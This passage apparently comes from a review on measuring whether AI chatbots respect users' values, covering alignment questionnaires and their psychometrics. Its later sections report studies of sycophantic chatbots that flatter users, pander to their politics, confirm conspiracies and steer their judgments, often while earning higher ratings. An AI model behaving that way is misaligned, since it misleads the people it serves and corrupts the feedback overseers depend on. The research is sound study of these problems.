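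Openness is a good answer to the complaint about hidden choices, but it doesn't change who has the final say. *Living constitutions* argues that asking for input without having to act on it can still be legitimate, as long as nobody mistakes this for granting binding authority. It concedes that the kind of contributions it proposes would mostly count as "tokenism" on Arnstein's ladder, a scale of how much power participation gives people. OpenAI's process asked only for input, because its reviewers could reject changes that participants supported.

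### Asking people about the finished model

A public process could be fair at every step and still produce a chatbot that its participants dislike. Collective Constitutional AI went furthest in checking for this, because people used the resulting model. But those people were paid raters, not the original participants, and they judged general helpfulness and harm. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the model followed the public's principles.

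The other projects stopped at an earlier stage. Experts, not members of the public, judged the 65 answers in *Chain of Alignment*. Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants about the process and the graph, but left training a model for later work. OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, though it says that would be the way to find out whether it had understood the participants. Zhang and colleagues did train models to favor particular values, but another language model judged the results. The training worked much better with more varied answers.

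A direct check would be fairly cheap. Researchers could invite some of the original participants back and show them answers from the new model and an older one without saying which is which. They could then ask whether each answer meets the group's agreed principles, and whether the participants still want those principles after seeing their effects. For example, a participant who had voted for "least scary" could read the refusal to tell a ghost story and say whether she had meant that.

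## Measuring perceived alignment with questionnaires

Most researchers who ask people whether a finished chatbot respects their values have written their own questions, so two studies can both report high "alignment" without having measured the same thing. The Perceived Value Alignment Scale, by Hegemann and colleagues, is an attempt at a common measure. It has 13 statements, or *items*, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

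### From 1,429 items to 13

The team took 1,429 items from existing questionnaires, which they found by searching for studies of how people work with AI. Their search terms included "teaming", "shared understanding" and "value alignment". They then reworded the items to apply to any system, so that a statement about ChatGPT became one about "this system". A language model did most of the rewording, following examples that the researchers had written or edited.

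| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Collect items from existing questionnaires | 1,429 |
| Remove repeats and clearly unrelated items | 384 |
| Remove items that suit only one kind of use, such as chat | 274 |
| Keep the items that experts find relevant | 106 |
| Drop items that barely correlate with the rest | 103 |
| Exploratory factor analysis | 15 |
| Confirmatory factor analysis | 13 |

The expert ratings test *content validity*, which means that the items cover the concept and nothing outside it. Seven researchers who had published on value alignment or scale development rated each item's relevance from 1 to 4, and the team kept items that averaged above 2.5. This cutoff was low, since an item would pass if four experts found it highly relevant and the other three found it not relevant at all. Two of the seven didn't rate themselves as experts in either field.

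Next, about 600 people in the US and the UK each watched or read one of six scenarios and rated all 106 items. The scenarios included a self-driving car and a care robot that enforced health goals against the wishes of the person it was looking after.

The researchers analyzed these ratings with *exploratory factor analysis*, a method for finding groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. For example, people who agree that a system "can put itself in my shoes" may also tend to agree that it understands how its actions affect them. In the analysis, an underlying *factor* accounts for such a pattern. An item's *loading* measures how closely its ratings follow the factor, much like a correlation. With a loading of 0.80, the factor accounts for 64% (0.80 squared) of the differences in people's ratings of that item.

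The researchers chose two factors because a plot of how much each additional factor explained leveled off after two. One numerical rule gave eight and another gave six, but the researchers argue that such rules pick up trivial factors when many items overlap, as these did. Their argument is plausible, but the choice of two factors was still partly a matter of judgment.

They then kept only items that loaded at least 0.60 on one factor and no more than 0.20 on the other. Of the 103 items, 32 failed because they loaded too weakly and 56 because they were related to both factors. The final scale therefore separates the two factors much more cleanly than the original items did.

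The first factor is *value understanding*, or whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user and why. The second is *value manifestation*, or whether its actions and their results reflect what matters to the user. (The team's definition of alignment distinguishes values, goals and preferences, but people's ratings did not divide along those lines.) The table shows three items for each factor, slightly shortened, with their loadings in the final version:

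| Factor | Item | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The system understands how its actions affect me | 0.79 |
| Understanding | The system understands the world around us | 0.73 |
| Understanding | The system knows why I prefer a certain action | 0.70 |
| Manifestation | The system prefers a different outcome than I do | 0.69 |
| Manifestation | I reject the system's preferred action | 0.84 |
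| Manifestation | The system led me away from what I wanted | 0.80 |

These six items also make up a short form for studies with limited time. An algorithm picked them because they best reproduce the full scores, and the short and full versions correlate at 0.96.

In *confirmatory factor analysis*, researchers specify in advance which items belong to which factor and test whether this arrangement fits a new group of people. The team dropped one item because it nearly duplicated another, and a second because its loading was only 0.27. The remaining 13 items fit well, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.97. A CFI of 1 is a perfect fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

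However, the team removed the two items after looking at the new data and then calculated the fit from the same data. The 13-item version and the short form still need to be tested on people whose answers weren't used to develop them. This should be easy, because another 495 people later filled in the scale for a different part of the study.

The paper's abstract gives sample sizes of 607 for the first study and 259 for the second, while its methods section gives 601 and 296. The numbers differ mainly because the abstract counts the first group before the researchers removed careless answers and the second group afterward. The exploratory analysis used 518 people and the confirmatory analysis 259, which matches the paper's total of 777 for the short form. Small discrepancies remain, but they would hardly change the results. For example, removing 41 people from 296, as the paper describes,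 would leave 255 rather than 259, so the second study probably started with 300.

### Scoring the answers

The manifestation items all describe something going wrong, so researchers first reverse them by subtracting each answer from 6. Strong agreement that the system "led me away from what I wanted" then counts as 1 instead of 5. The scores are

$$VU = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} u_i \qquad VM = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} (6 - m_i) \qquad \text{PVAS} = \frac{VU + VM}{2}$$

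where $u_i$ and $m_i$ are a person's answers to the understanding and manifestation items.

Suppose the woman with the palpitations rates the chatbot that told her to see a doctor. She answers the eight understanding items with 3, 2, 2, 2, 3, 1, 3 and 4, which average 2.5. She answers the five manifestation items with 2, 1, 2, 3 and 2. These become 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4 after reversal, which average 4.0. Her overall score is (2.5 + 4.0) / 2 = 3.25. A plain average of all 13 answers after reversal would be 3.08, because the eight understanding items would have more weight than the five manifestation items.

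A different chatbot might score 4.0 for understanding and 2.5 for manifestation, which also gives an overall score of 3.25. The woman would feel that this chatbot understood her but would object to what it did. Hegemann and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both factor scores. They suggest that a system like the first behaves acceptably but doesn't show that it recognized what mattered, so its developers might improve how it explains itself. A system like the second may lack the ability or permission to act on what it has understood.

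Nobody has established what a typical score is, so a score of 3.25 can't be called good or bad on its own. Researchers can only compare scores across systems, versions of a system, or moments in time.

### Reliability and validity

A scale is *reliable* if it gives consistent results. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items, $k$, and the average correlation between them, $\bar{r}$. In its standardized form,

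$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

Alpha was 0.91 for manifestation and 0.89 for understanding, well above the usual minimum of 0.70. Adding items raises alpha even if the average correlation between them stays the same. An average correlation of about 0.50 is enough for the eight understanding items to reach 0.89, whereas the five manifestation items reach 0.91 only with an average of about 0.66. A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure alignment, since five statements about a chatbot's spelling could have an equally high alpha.

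A scale has *discriminant validity* if it does more than duplicate a measure of something else. To test this, the team had 225 people also fill in established questionnaires about trust in automation, how creepy a technology seems, and their own tendency to engage with technology. The test uses the ratio of correlations between items on different scales to correlations between items on the same scale. A ratio near 1 would mean the two scales are indistinguishable, and the team set the limit at 0.85. The highest ratio was 0.76, between manifestation and trust in a system's reliability and competence, so the two are distinguishable, though close.

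A scale should also correlate with measures of related concepts (*convergent validity*). As the team predicted, people who perceived more alignment also trusted the system more (correlations of 0.64 for manifestation and 0.60 for understanding) and found it less creepy (−0.54 and −0.45).

The last test checked *known-groups validity*, which means that groups expected to score differently do so. The team showed each of 658 people one of four scenarios. In two, a self-driving car turned left across traffic, either waiting carefully or taking a risk. In the other two, a user asked an AI travel agent for a budget trip to London, and the agent either planned a trip to London, England, or planned one to London, Ontario, and ignored the budget.

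| Comparison | Manifestation | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Careful car vs. risky car | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| London, England vs. London, Ontario | 0.96 | 0.45 |

The numbers are values of Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.96 means that a random person who saw the English trip would give a higher score than a random person who saw the Canadian one about 75% of the time. With a *d* of 0.24, the figure is only 57%. On the short form, the difference in understanding between the two cars (0.20) was small enough to be due to chance.

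### Alignment or competence?

These comparisons show that scores on the scale change with a system's behavior, but not that they depend on values in particular. An AI that plans a trip to the wrong London has made a mistake whatever its user values. Ignoring the budget is closer to a conflict with something the user cares about, but the scenario combines both errors, so it's unclear which one affected the scores. The car scenarios have a similar problem, since almost everyone wants to avoid a crash.

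A better test would hold competence constant by showing the same conduct to people with different values. For example, researchers could show the email refusing a thesis extension to people who put consistency first and to people who put care for the student first. If the scale measures value alignment, the first group should rate the email high and the second should rate it low. If it mainly measures competence, the two groups' ratings should be similar.

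Participants were also judging encounters that weren't their own. Someone reading about a stranger's holiday has to imagine what she would have wanted before she can say whether the system led her away from it. Scenarios show every participant in a group exactly the same thing, and they let researchers recruit hundreds of people cheaply. But the scale is meant to measure what people perceive after interacting with a system, and Hegemann and colleagues acknowledge that longer, real interactions may involve things their scenarios miss. For instance, a short scenario is unlikely to show a chatbot losing track of what its user has said.

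The origin of the items also limits what the scale covers. Three of the five manifestation items come from a study of an AI design tool, and the other two come from a questionnaire about how drivers cooperate with their cars. The team didn't ask users for their own criteria. None of the 13 items mentions values, privacy, fairness or honesty, although some of the experts suggested covering privacy.

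General wording lets researchers use the same scale for a car and a chatbot. They can learn that people perceive one system as better aligned than another, but not which of those people's criteria the lower-rated one failed. To find out, they would have to add questions about specific criteria, ideally ones that users had named themselves.

### Positive and negative wording

All five manifestation items are worded negatively and all eight understanding items positively, so the two factors may partly reflect wording. The original manifestation factor included one positive item, which said that the user could influence the system's decisions, but the team dropped it because its loading was 0.27. It may have loaded weakly because it was positive, or because influencing a system is different from agreeing with what it does.

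Some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Suppose someone answers 4 to all 13 items. Her understanding score is 4, but her manifestation score is 2 because those items are reverse-scored. A researcher might conclude that the system understood her but couldn't act on that understanding, when she had merely agreed with everything. Her overall score would be 3, the midpoint, so this habit distorts the overall score less than the two factor scores. The team excluded people who gave long runs of identical answers, but this check would have missed people with a milder tendency to agree.

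The wording of a questionnaire's items can strongly affect its factor structure. Zeng, Wen and Zhang (2020), in *How Does the Valence of Wording Affect Features of a Scale?*, gave 1,132 students one of four versions of the same 20-item questionnaire on student burnout. Two versions mixed positive and negative wording, one was all positive, and one was all negative. A single factor fit both unmixed versions reasonably well (CFI = 0.93) but fit the mixed ones badly (0.27 and 0.64). The mixed versions produced two factors, one for each kind of wording, which were almost uncorrelated (−0.08 and 0.13).

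Students in that study chose a version by number, without knowing how the versions differed, rather than being assigned one at random. It is hard to see how this could explain such large differences. Parallel analysis suggested six factors for the alignment items, and Zeng and colleagues consider it the most accurate way to choose the number of factors.

Researchers have misread this kind of pattern before. The System Usability Scale, a popular questionnaire about ease of use, alternates positive and negative items. In 2009, James Lewis and Jeff Sauro reported that it measured two things, usability and learnability, in a paper that drew more than 350 citations. In *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale* (2017), they analyzed 9,156 completed questionnaires. A model that divided the items into usability and learnability fit the data poorly (CFI = 0.84), while one that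 divided them into positive and negative items fit well (0.96). Lewis and Sauro withdrew their earlier recommendation and advised researchers to treat the questionnaire as a measure of one thing.

A split between positive and negative items can also reflect two distinct attitudes. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested the most common trust questionnaire in AI research on 1,485 people, who watched videos of chatbots and self-driving cars behaving well or badly. The seven positive and five negative items formed separate factors, which the researchers interpret as trust and distrust. They acknowledge that wording could explain the result but argue that the distinction makes sense in theory. For example, someone can trust a chatbot to write poems but actively distrust its scientific references.

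They also found that positive feelings were related more strongly to trust (0.41) than to distrust (−0.17), while negative feelings were related more strongly to distrust. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the questionnaire on feelings also has separate positive and negative items. People who respond differently to positive and negative wording could have produced the same pattern on both questionnaires.

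People can answer positive and negative items differently for several reasons, including carelessness. *More than just noise* cites simulations in which careless answers to reversed items from 10% of respondents produced spurious factors. Careful answers can have the same effect. Elek, Cígler and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, point out that a person of average height would correctly disagree with both "I am tall" and "I am short". Standard factor analysis assumes that people who reject one statement will accept the other, so it may produce a second factor from the mismatch. Similarly, someone who asked a chatbot for a train time could reasonably deny both that it put itself in her shoes and that it led her away from what she wanted.

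The difference between positive and negative wording probably doesn't fully explain the results on the alignment scale. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, good and bad behavior affected scores on positive and negative items about equally, accounting for 45% of the variation in trust and 41% of the variation in distrust. On the alignment scale, behavior affected manifestation scores two to three times as strongly as understanding scores. The items also differ in content. Several understanding items describe a very humanlike machine, one that understands things "as a human would" or has an identity similar to the user's. Someone who believes that no machine understands anything would reject these statements for both the careful car and the risky car.

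Researchers could test how much the wording contributes by writing every item both ways and randomly assigning people to different versions. "The outcome matched what I had aimed for" should group with the other manifestation items if content matters most, and with the understanding items if wording does. Elek and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether to use reversed items. These items are usually meant to cancel out the tendency to agree, but they can only do so within a factor that has items of both kinds.

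### Eight standards, one factor

The alignment scale measures how people judge a system in general, whereas the questionnaire in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, by Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, covers eight specific standards, which makes it possible to test whether people judge them separately. In the study, 752 people in the UK rated the chatbot they used most on truthfulness, privacy, fairness, safety, robustness, transparency, accountability and compliance with the law. Each standard had one item, rated from 0 to 10, that began "I trust my primary LLM will" (LLM stands for large language model).

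The researchers took the standards from TrustLLM, a framework for testing language models. They replaced its "machine ethics" category with legal compliance because they thought users couldn't reliably judge a machine's ethics. This may have changed what the questionnaire measures, since a chatbot can treat someone badly without breaking any law.

The eight ratings largely reflected one factor. Correlations between them ranged from 0.43 to 0.67, and the first factor in the exploratory analysis accounted for 64% of the variation. Alpha was 0.90, almost the same as the formula above gives for eight items with an average correlation of 0.55.

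The evidence for a single factor is good but not perfect. The model's RMSEA, a common measure of misfit, was 0.09, and researchers usually want less than 0.08. Yankouskaya and colleagues ran simulations to show that such a value could arise by chance, but 95% of their simulated values were between about 0.05 and 0.08, so the actual value was higher than almost all of them. The model also allowed some pairs of items to correlate for reasons other than the shared factor, and it fit worse in simulations without this allowance. People therefore seem to have one dominant impression, plus some smaller distinctions that a single factor misses.

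### What the single factor means

One explanation is a *halo effect*, in which users form a general impression of a chatbot and rate everything accordingly. Ratings of truthfulness and privacy had the second-highest correlation of the 28 pairs (0.66), even though whether a chatbot gets its facts right has little to do with how its company stores data. Users can rarely check how a company handles their data, so they may judge privacy by what they think of the chatbot's answers. People may also have felt they should answer all eight items alike because the items began with the same words about trust.

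Other results fit this explanation. People who said the chatbot helped them more in their personal lives gave it higher total scores, and so did more agreeable people, even though neither helpfulness nor the user's personality affects whether a chatbot is fair or private. However, people who already trust a chatbot may ask it for more personal help, which could also explain the link between helpfulness and scores.

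The study also left out people who neither used their main chatbot often nor relied on it much. Someone who liked a chatbot's answers but stopped using it because of its data policy would probably have rated truthfulness high and privacy low. Excluding such people may make the standards appear more closely connected than they are.

People can rate the standards differently even when their ratings form a single factor. Privacy had the lowest average (5.9 out of 10) and robustness, or performing well across topics, the highest (7.9). Factor analysis doesn't capture these differences in averages because it uses correlations. If one user gives truthfulness a 9 and privacy a 7, and another gives them a 6 and a 4, their ratings rise and fall together even though both consider privacy the weaker point. The total score would hide that shared complaint. Yankouskaya and colleagues warn that it could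 also hide a change over time, such as better accuracy but worse privacy, so they suggest also looking at individual items, with caution.

The other explanation is that people do judge the standards separately, but one item per standard can't show it. Person $i$'s rating of standard $j$ has four parts:

$$x_{ij} = \mu_j + \lambda_j F_i + s_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the average rating of that standard, $F_i$ is the person's general impression of the chatbot, and $\lambda_j$ is how strongly that impression affects the rating. The term $s_{ij}$ is the person's specific opinion about the standard, and $e_{ij}$ is random error, such as from a misread question.

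In the confirmatory analysis, the general factor accounted for 44% of the variation in people's answers to the privacy question. The other 56% combines specific opinions about privacy with error, and one question isn't enough to separate them. With three questions about privacy, a person's specific opinion would have affected all three answers, while random errors would have differed between questions. Privacy might then have emerged as a separate factor.

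Questionnaires designed to measure several things do yield more factors. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a survey about using chatbots for emotional support, treats privacy, perceived bias and trust as three of seven separate factors and reports a good fit (CFI = 0.94). The paper reports testing this model on 672 people, half of its sample, and gives an RMSEA of 0.048. However, its other fit statistics imply an RMSEA of about 0.068 for that number of people, and 0.048 would match a sample about twice as large. The test may have included the people whose answers helped shape the model, so it may not have been independent.

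Other questionnaires divide people's judgments differently. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) finds four factors: affective trust (an emotional bond); trust in competence; benevolence and integrity; and perceived risk. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) finds three, which concern capability, warmth and care, and transparency. But the transparency items ask whether people *would* trust AI more if it could explain itself, whereas the other items describe AI as it is. The transparency items could therefore form a separate factor because they are worded differently, as can happen with negatively worded items.

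The number of factors evidently depends on what researchers ask and how they ask it, so none of these results gives the true number of standards people use. The same applies to longer lists, such as the 13 standards and 68 criteria of Benk and colleagues. Their survey asked how important each standard is, not how well a particular chatbot meets it. People can care about privacy and fairness for separate reasons but lack the evidence to judge a chatbot on each separately.

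A list of standards can therefore be useful to developers even if users' ratings reflect a single factor. An auditor can check data handling and equal treatment independently of what users believe. But a developer who sees a low rating for fairness shouldn't assume that fairness is the problem, because users may dislike the chatbot overall. Similarly, a higher privacy rating after an update doesn't show that users noticed better privacy if the update also made the answers more helpful.

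An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could have people use the same chatbot, tell a random half that the company sells conversations, and then ask everyone several questions about each standard. If only the privacy ratings were lower in the informed half, people would be judging privacy separately. If the truthfulness ratings were lower by just as much, they would mostly reflect a general impression, because the chatbot's answers would have been equally truthful in both groups.

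## When a user's approval is a poor guide

A user's approval of a chatbot, even when a questionnaire records it accurately, doesn't settle whether the chatbot respects her values. She may be unable to see the conduct that matters. The chatbot may have changed the judgment she uses to rate it. Or she may approve of something in the moment that she would reject after thinking it over.

All of these could happen to the woman with the palpitations. She might give the chatbot five stars while the company passes her questions to advertisers. If it told her she was right to keep her symptoms from her husband, she might become surer of this and think better of the chatbot for agreeing. She might gratefully send him a message it had written, then wish the next morning she had used her own words.

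The user would need an auditor's help to judge whether the company sells her data, because this is a credence criterion, which she can't settle by thinking harder. The other two problems are harder to fix, and most research on them has focused on flattery.

### Flattering answers

Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery by an AI *sycophancy*. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives an example. If you ask a chatbot whether movies are getting longer or it's just you, it will probably agree that they are, just as it would if you asked whether they are getting shorter. Someone who asks only one of these questions has no reason to suspect sycophancy.

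In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose top comment said that the poster had. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may flatter less.

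The team then ran two experiments on people and added a third for the version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. The three experiments had 2,405 US participants in total. In two of them, people imagined that they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

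The table shows how people who got the flattering version differed from those who got the critical one, in the first experiment with imagined conflicts and in the one with real conflicts:

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
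| Trust in the AI's ability | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

People did not seem to notice the flattery. They called the flattering AI "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one. The critical AI also got good ratings. In the live chats, the flattering AI scored 0.46 points (9%) higher for quality, so the critical AI must have averaged about 5 out of 7. A developer who saw only a score of 5 or 5.5 could not tell which AI a user had talked to.

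The experiments can't show how flattery compares with balanced advice, because the alternative was an AI instructed to disapprove. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. Reddit commenters had judged the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the real ones discussed in the live chats, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous cases. Some participants may therefore have been right about their conduct before the critical AI changed their minds. The live experiment shows that an AI can change how people view their own conduct while they rate it as a good adviser, but not which group ended up with the more accurate view.

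Political opinions seem open to the same influence. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four models. According to the news site PsyPost, the researchers concluded that people's "preference for and blindness to" flattering AI could create echo chambers.

Flattery may also have effects that no rating of a single conversation could capture. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Flattering AI immediately gave users emotional support and reassurance about their worth, but it also changed how they approached their closest relationships. A user could truthfully report that every chat had helped her and not connect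 the chats with her growing impatience with her friends. (Cheng and Lee are also among the authors of this paper, so it isn't fully independent of the earlier experiments.)

### Approval and regret

People may not regret taking an AI's advice until days later, which makes regret hard to study in a short experiment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of it in real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where both lead authors work. They focused on conversations that lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

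A transcript rarely reveals what a user values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for such effects. For example, a conversation had this potential if the user kept asking the chatbot who was right in her relationship, or had it write all her messages to her partner. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem, a potential for false beliefs, appeared in about 1,100 of them (0.076%). Including moderate cases, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had the potential for at least one of the three effects.

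The researchers also classified another set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects got a larger share of thumbs up than average.

The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had happened. Approval was well below average where users seemed to have made value judgments or taken actions that were not their own. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's regret. People who had sent messages written by the AI said things like "it wasn't me". But approval was still above average where users had adopted false beliefs. Some had come to believe elaborate conspiracies that the chatbot had confirmed, and most of them expressed no regret.

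These ratings are only rough evidence. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. A conversation with a high potential for harm may also cause none, as when someone asks for help with a breakup message, gets a good one, and has every reason to click thumbs up. The classifications are imprecise too. Over 95% were within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels.

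### Political slant

At least in principle, someone can check whether a user's belief in a conspiracy is true. Political slant is harder to check because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, and part of what they are judging is whether the answer seems fair to its readers.

The largest study of political slant in AI answers relied on users' judgments. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics without knowing which model wrote each one. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. Stanford GSB, the business school of one of the researchers, reports that people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived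 slant, especially among Republicans, and made users more satisfied.

These perceptions are hard to dismiss as partisanship because the parties agree, and Democrats who say that an answer favors Democrats are not just objecting to views they dislike. Approval from someone who shares an answer's politics is much weaker evidence that the answer is balanced. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) found that people were worse at detecting bias in media statements that matched their own politics. Some people may also prefer a slant. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) let participants choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot for checking facts, and 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

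Approval from both sides is therefore better evidence of balance, but only if both sides have judged the same answers. *AI Pandering* describes conversations between chatbots and simulated users with various political views. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial position in 60–90% of conversations, and their stated confidence in the same facts varied with the user's apparent politics. If chatbots do this with real people, a liberal and a conservative could each call a chatbot fair because it had agreed with them, and they would have to read each other's conversations to find out that it had agreed with both.

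Perceived slant can also change when the model hasn't. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. In every conversation, the model had the same instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed, and saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians.

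Participants who saw the message were more likely to perceive a bias against their own party. Their agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.20 points among people who saw no message, so the message made the chatbot 28% less persuasive. They also wrote more and argued more. People may therefore judge a chatbot to be biased because of what they have heard about it rather than because of its answers.

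A slanted chatbot can also change the views its users judge it by. The University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* reports that both Democrats and Republicans moved toward the position of whichever biased version of ChatGPT they talked to. Even unintended slant can have a small effect. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* reports that people who read an AI's ordinary summaries of two historical events gave slightly more liberal opinions about the events than people who read Wikipedia.

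Removing perceived slant is not always an improvement. Hall, who worked on the 24-model study, told Stanford GSB that people may perceive even a purely factual tone as biased, and that neutrality can favor the status quo. A developer who optimized for perceived neutrality might therefore train a chatbot to be vague about facts that one party dislikes.

### Whose values prevail over ten turns

Most of these ratings concern a single answer or a short chat, but the values a chatbot expresses can shift during a conversation. In *Model vs. User* (2026), Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues tested this with three open-weight models. They told each model to favor one of two opposing values from Schwartz's theory, such as self-direction over security, while a user pushed for the same value or the opposite one. Another language model played the user, so the study shows how models behave under pressure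 but not what people would notice or mind.

After each of ten turns, the researchers estimated the balance between the two values from the model's internal activity. They used a *probe*, a simple statistical model trained on texts labeled with Schwartz's values. Without any instructions, all three models leaned toward self-direction over security and toward universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) over power. When the model and the user pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched the model's uninstructed leaning won in 39 of 48 cases, whether that was the model's side or the user's.

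The researchers counted a win whenever the average score stayed on the favored side of zero, so a model that ignored both sets of instructions would also have produced a win. The 39 wins therefore do not mean that the model's leaning overcame a strong opponent each time. The probe was also only moderately accurate, and the researchers did not compare its scores with human judgments of the conversations.

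The changes over time matter more for user ratings. In one setup, the researchers told a model to favor self-direction while the user pushed for security. Its score was 2.10 in the first answer but 0.1 to 0.4 from the second answer on. A person who rated the first answer would have rated behavior that nearly disappeared in the next. In other setups, the values drifted back toward the model's default while the text stayed fluent, so a user could easily miss the change.

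### When ratings become a training signal

A misleading rating does more damage if developers train on it. They usually do this through a *preference model*, which learns to predict the answers people will rate highly and steers the chatbot's training toward them. The preference model can't distinguish an answer people like because it respects their values from one they like because it only seems to.

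If a developer used the Perceived Value Alignment Scale as the training signal, a chatbot could raise its score for understanding by repeating people's worries back to them and saying that sharing them must have been hard, without changing its advice or what happens to their data. It would learn to seem understanding, and its higher score would count as better alignment.

Training on user ratings could make a chatbot more flattering even if users only slightly prefer flattery. In the live chats studied by Cheng and colleagues, the confidence interval implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who had talked to the flattering AI would give a higher rating than a random person who had talked to the critical one about 59% of the time. One user would hardly notice this difference, but training on millions of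 ratings could pick it up. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* attributes chatbots' agreeableness partly to training on human feedback.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers would also favor answers in which a chatbot takes over the user's judgment. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into doing this, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The chatbot took over the user's judgment about as often in the chosen answers as in the full set. Training that also rewards honesty and harmlessness may therefore keep the problem from getting worse, but it didn't reduce the problem in this test. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

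Developers also have a commercial reason to tolerate flattery, since people are more willing to come back to an AI that agrees with them. But users don't accept unlimited flattery. Cheng and colleagues mention a GPT-4o update that flattered users so much it caused a public backlash. Flattery mild enough to be mistaken for good advice is more dangerous.

### The case for trusting the user

In much of this research, the user doesn't decide what went wrong. Reddit commenters decided who had behaved badly in the imagined conflicts, and a language model classified which users were giving up their own judgment. It isn't obvious why either assessment should override the user's own. If values are personal, nobody else is better able to judge whether an answer fits them. Someone who wants comfort after a quarrel, rather than a lecture on her share of the blame, may be getting what she values.

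Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They don't consider deference a problem in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors, and they acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They also warn that an AI could disempower the user by substituting its own value judgments for hers, however good its intentions. A chatbot that answered every request for advice with questions about the user's deeper values would be tiresome, and could be dangerous for someone in an acute crisis.

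Appeals to what people would endorse on reflection are also easy to abuse. Any critic can say that a user would agree with him if she thought harder, and nothing she says now could prove him wrong. A company could dismiss complaints in the same way, although ratings are one of the few ways ordinary users can influence a chatbot. Reflection doesn't always improve a judgment either. A woman who is rightly angry with her family may talk herself out of her anger by the next day because it is inconvenient.

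To be consistent, researchers who treat users' complaints as evidence of misalignment need a reason to discount their approval. One reason is that a complaint usually concerns something specific that the user saw, while approval of a chatbot as a whole also covers things the user couldn't see. This is a good reason to ask users narrower questions, but it doesn't justify ignoring their answers.

The objection is strongest when a user knows what the AI did, has had time to think about it and still approves, because other people then have little basis for overruling her. It is weaker when a user has the facts wrong. The woman with the palpitations can decide how much her privacy matters to her, but whether the company sold her data is a question of fact, and telling her that it did would not be paternalistic. Similarly, a man who believes that his colleagues are spying on him because a chatbot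 "confirmed" it is mistaken about what his colleagues are doing rather than about his own values.

The hardest cases are when the AI has changed the user's values, as it may when people come to see themselves the way it describes them. Suppose months of conversation have convinced the woman that secrecy matters more than closeness. She might sincerely approve of the chatbot, even though she would have been appalled before it changed her mind. Asking her to reflect won't settle whether it respected her values, because she would now judge it by her new ones.

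### Improving the verdict

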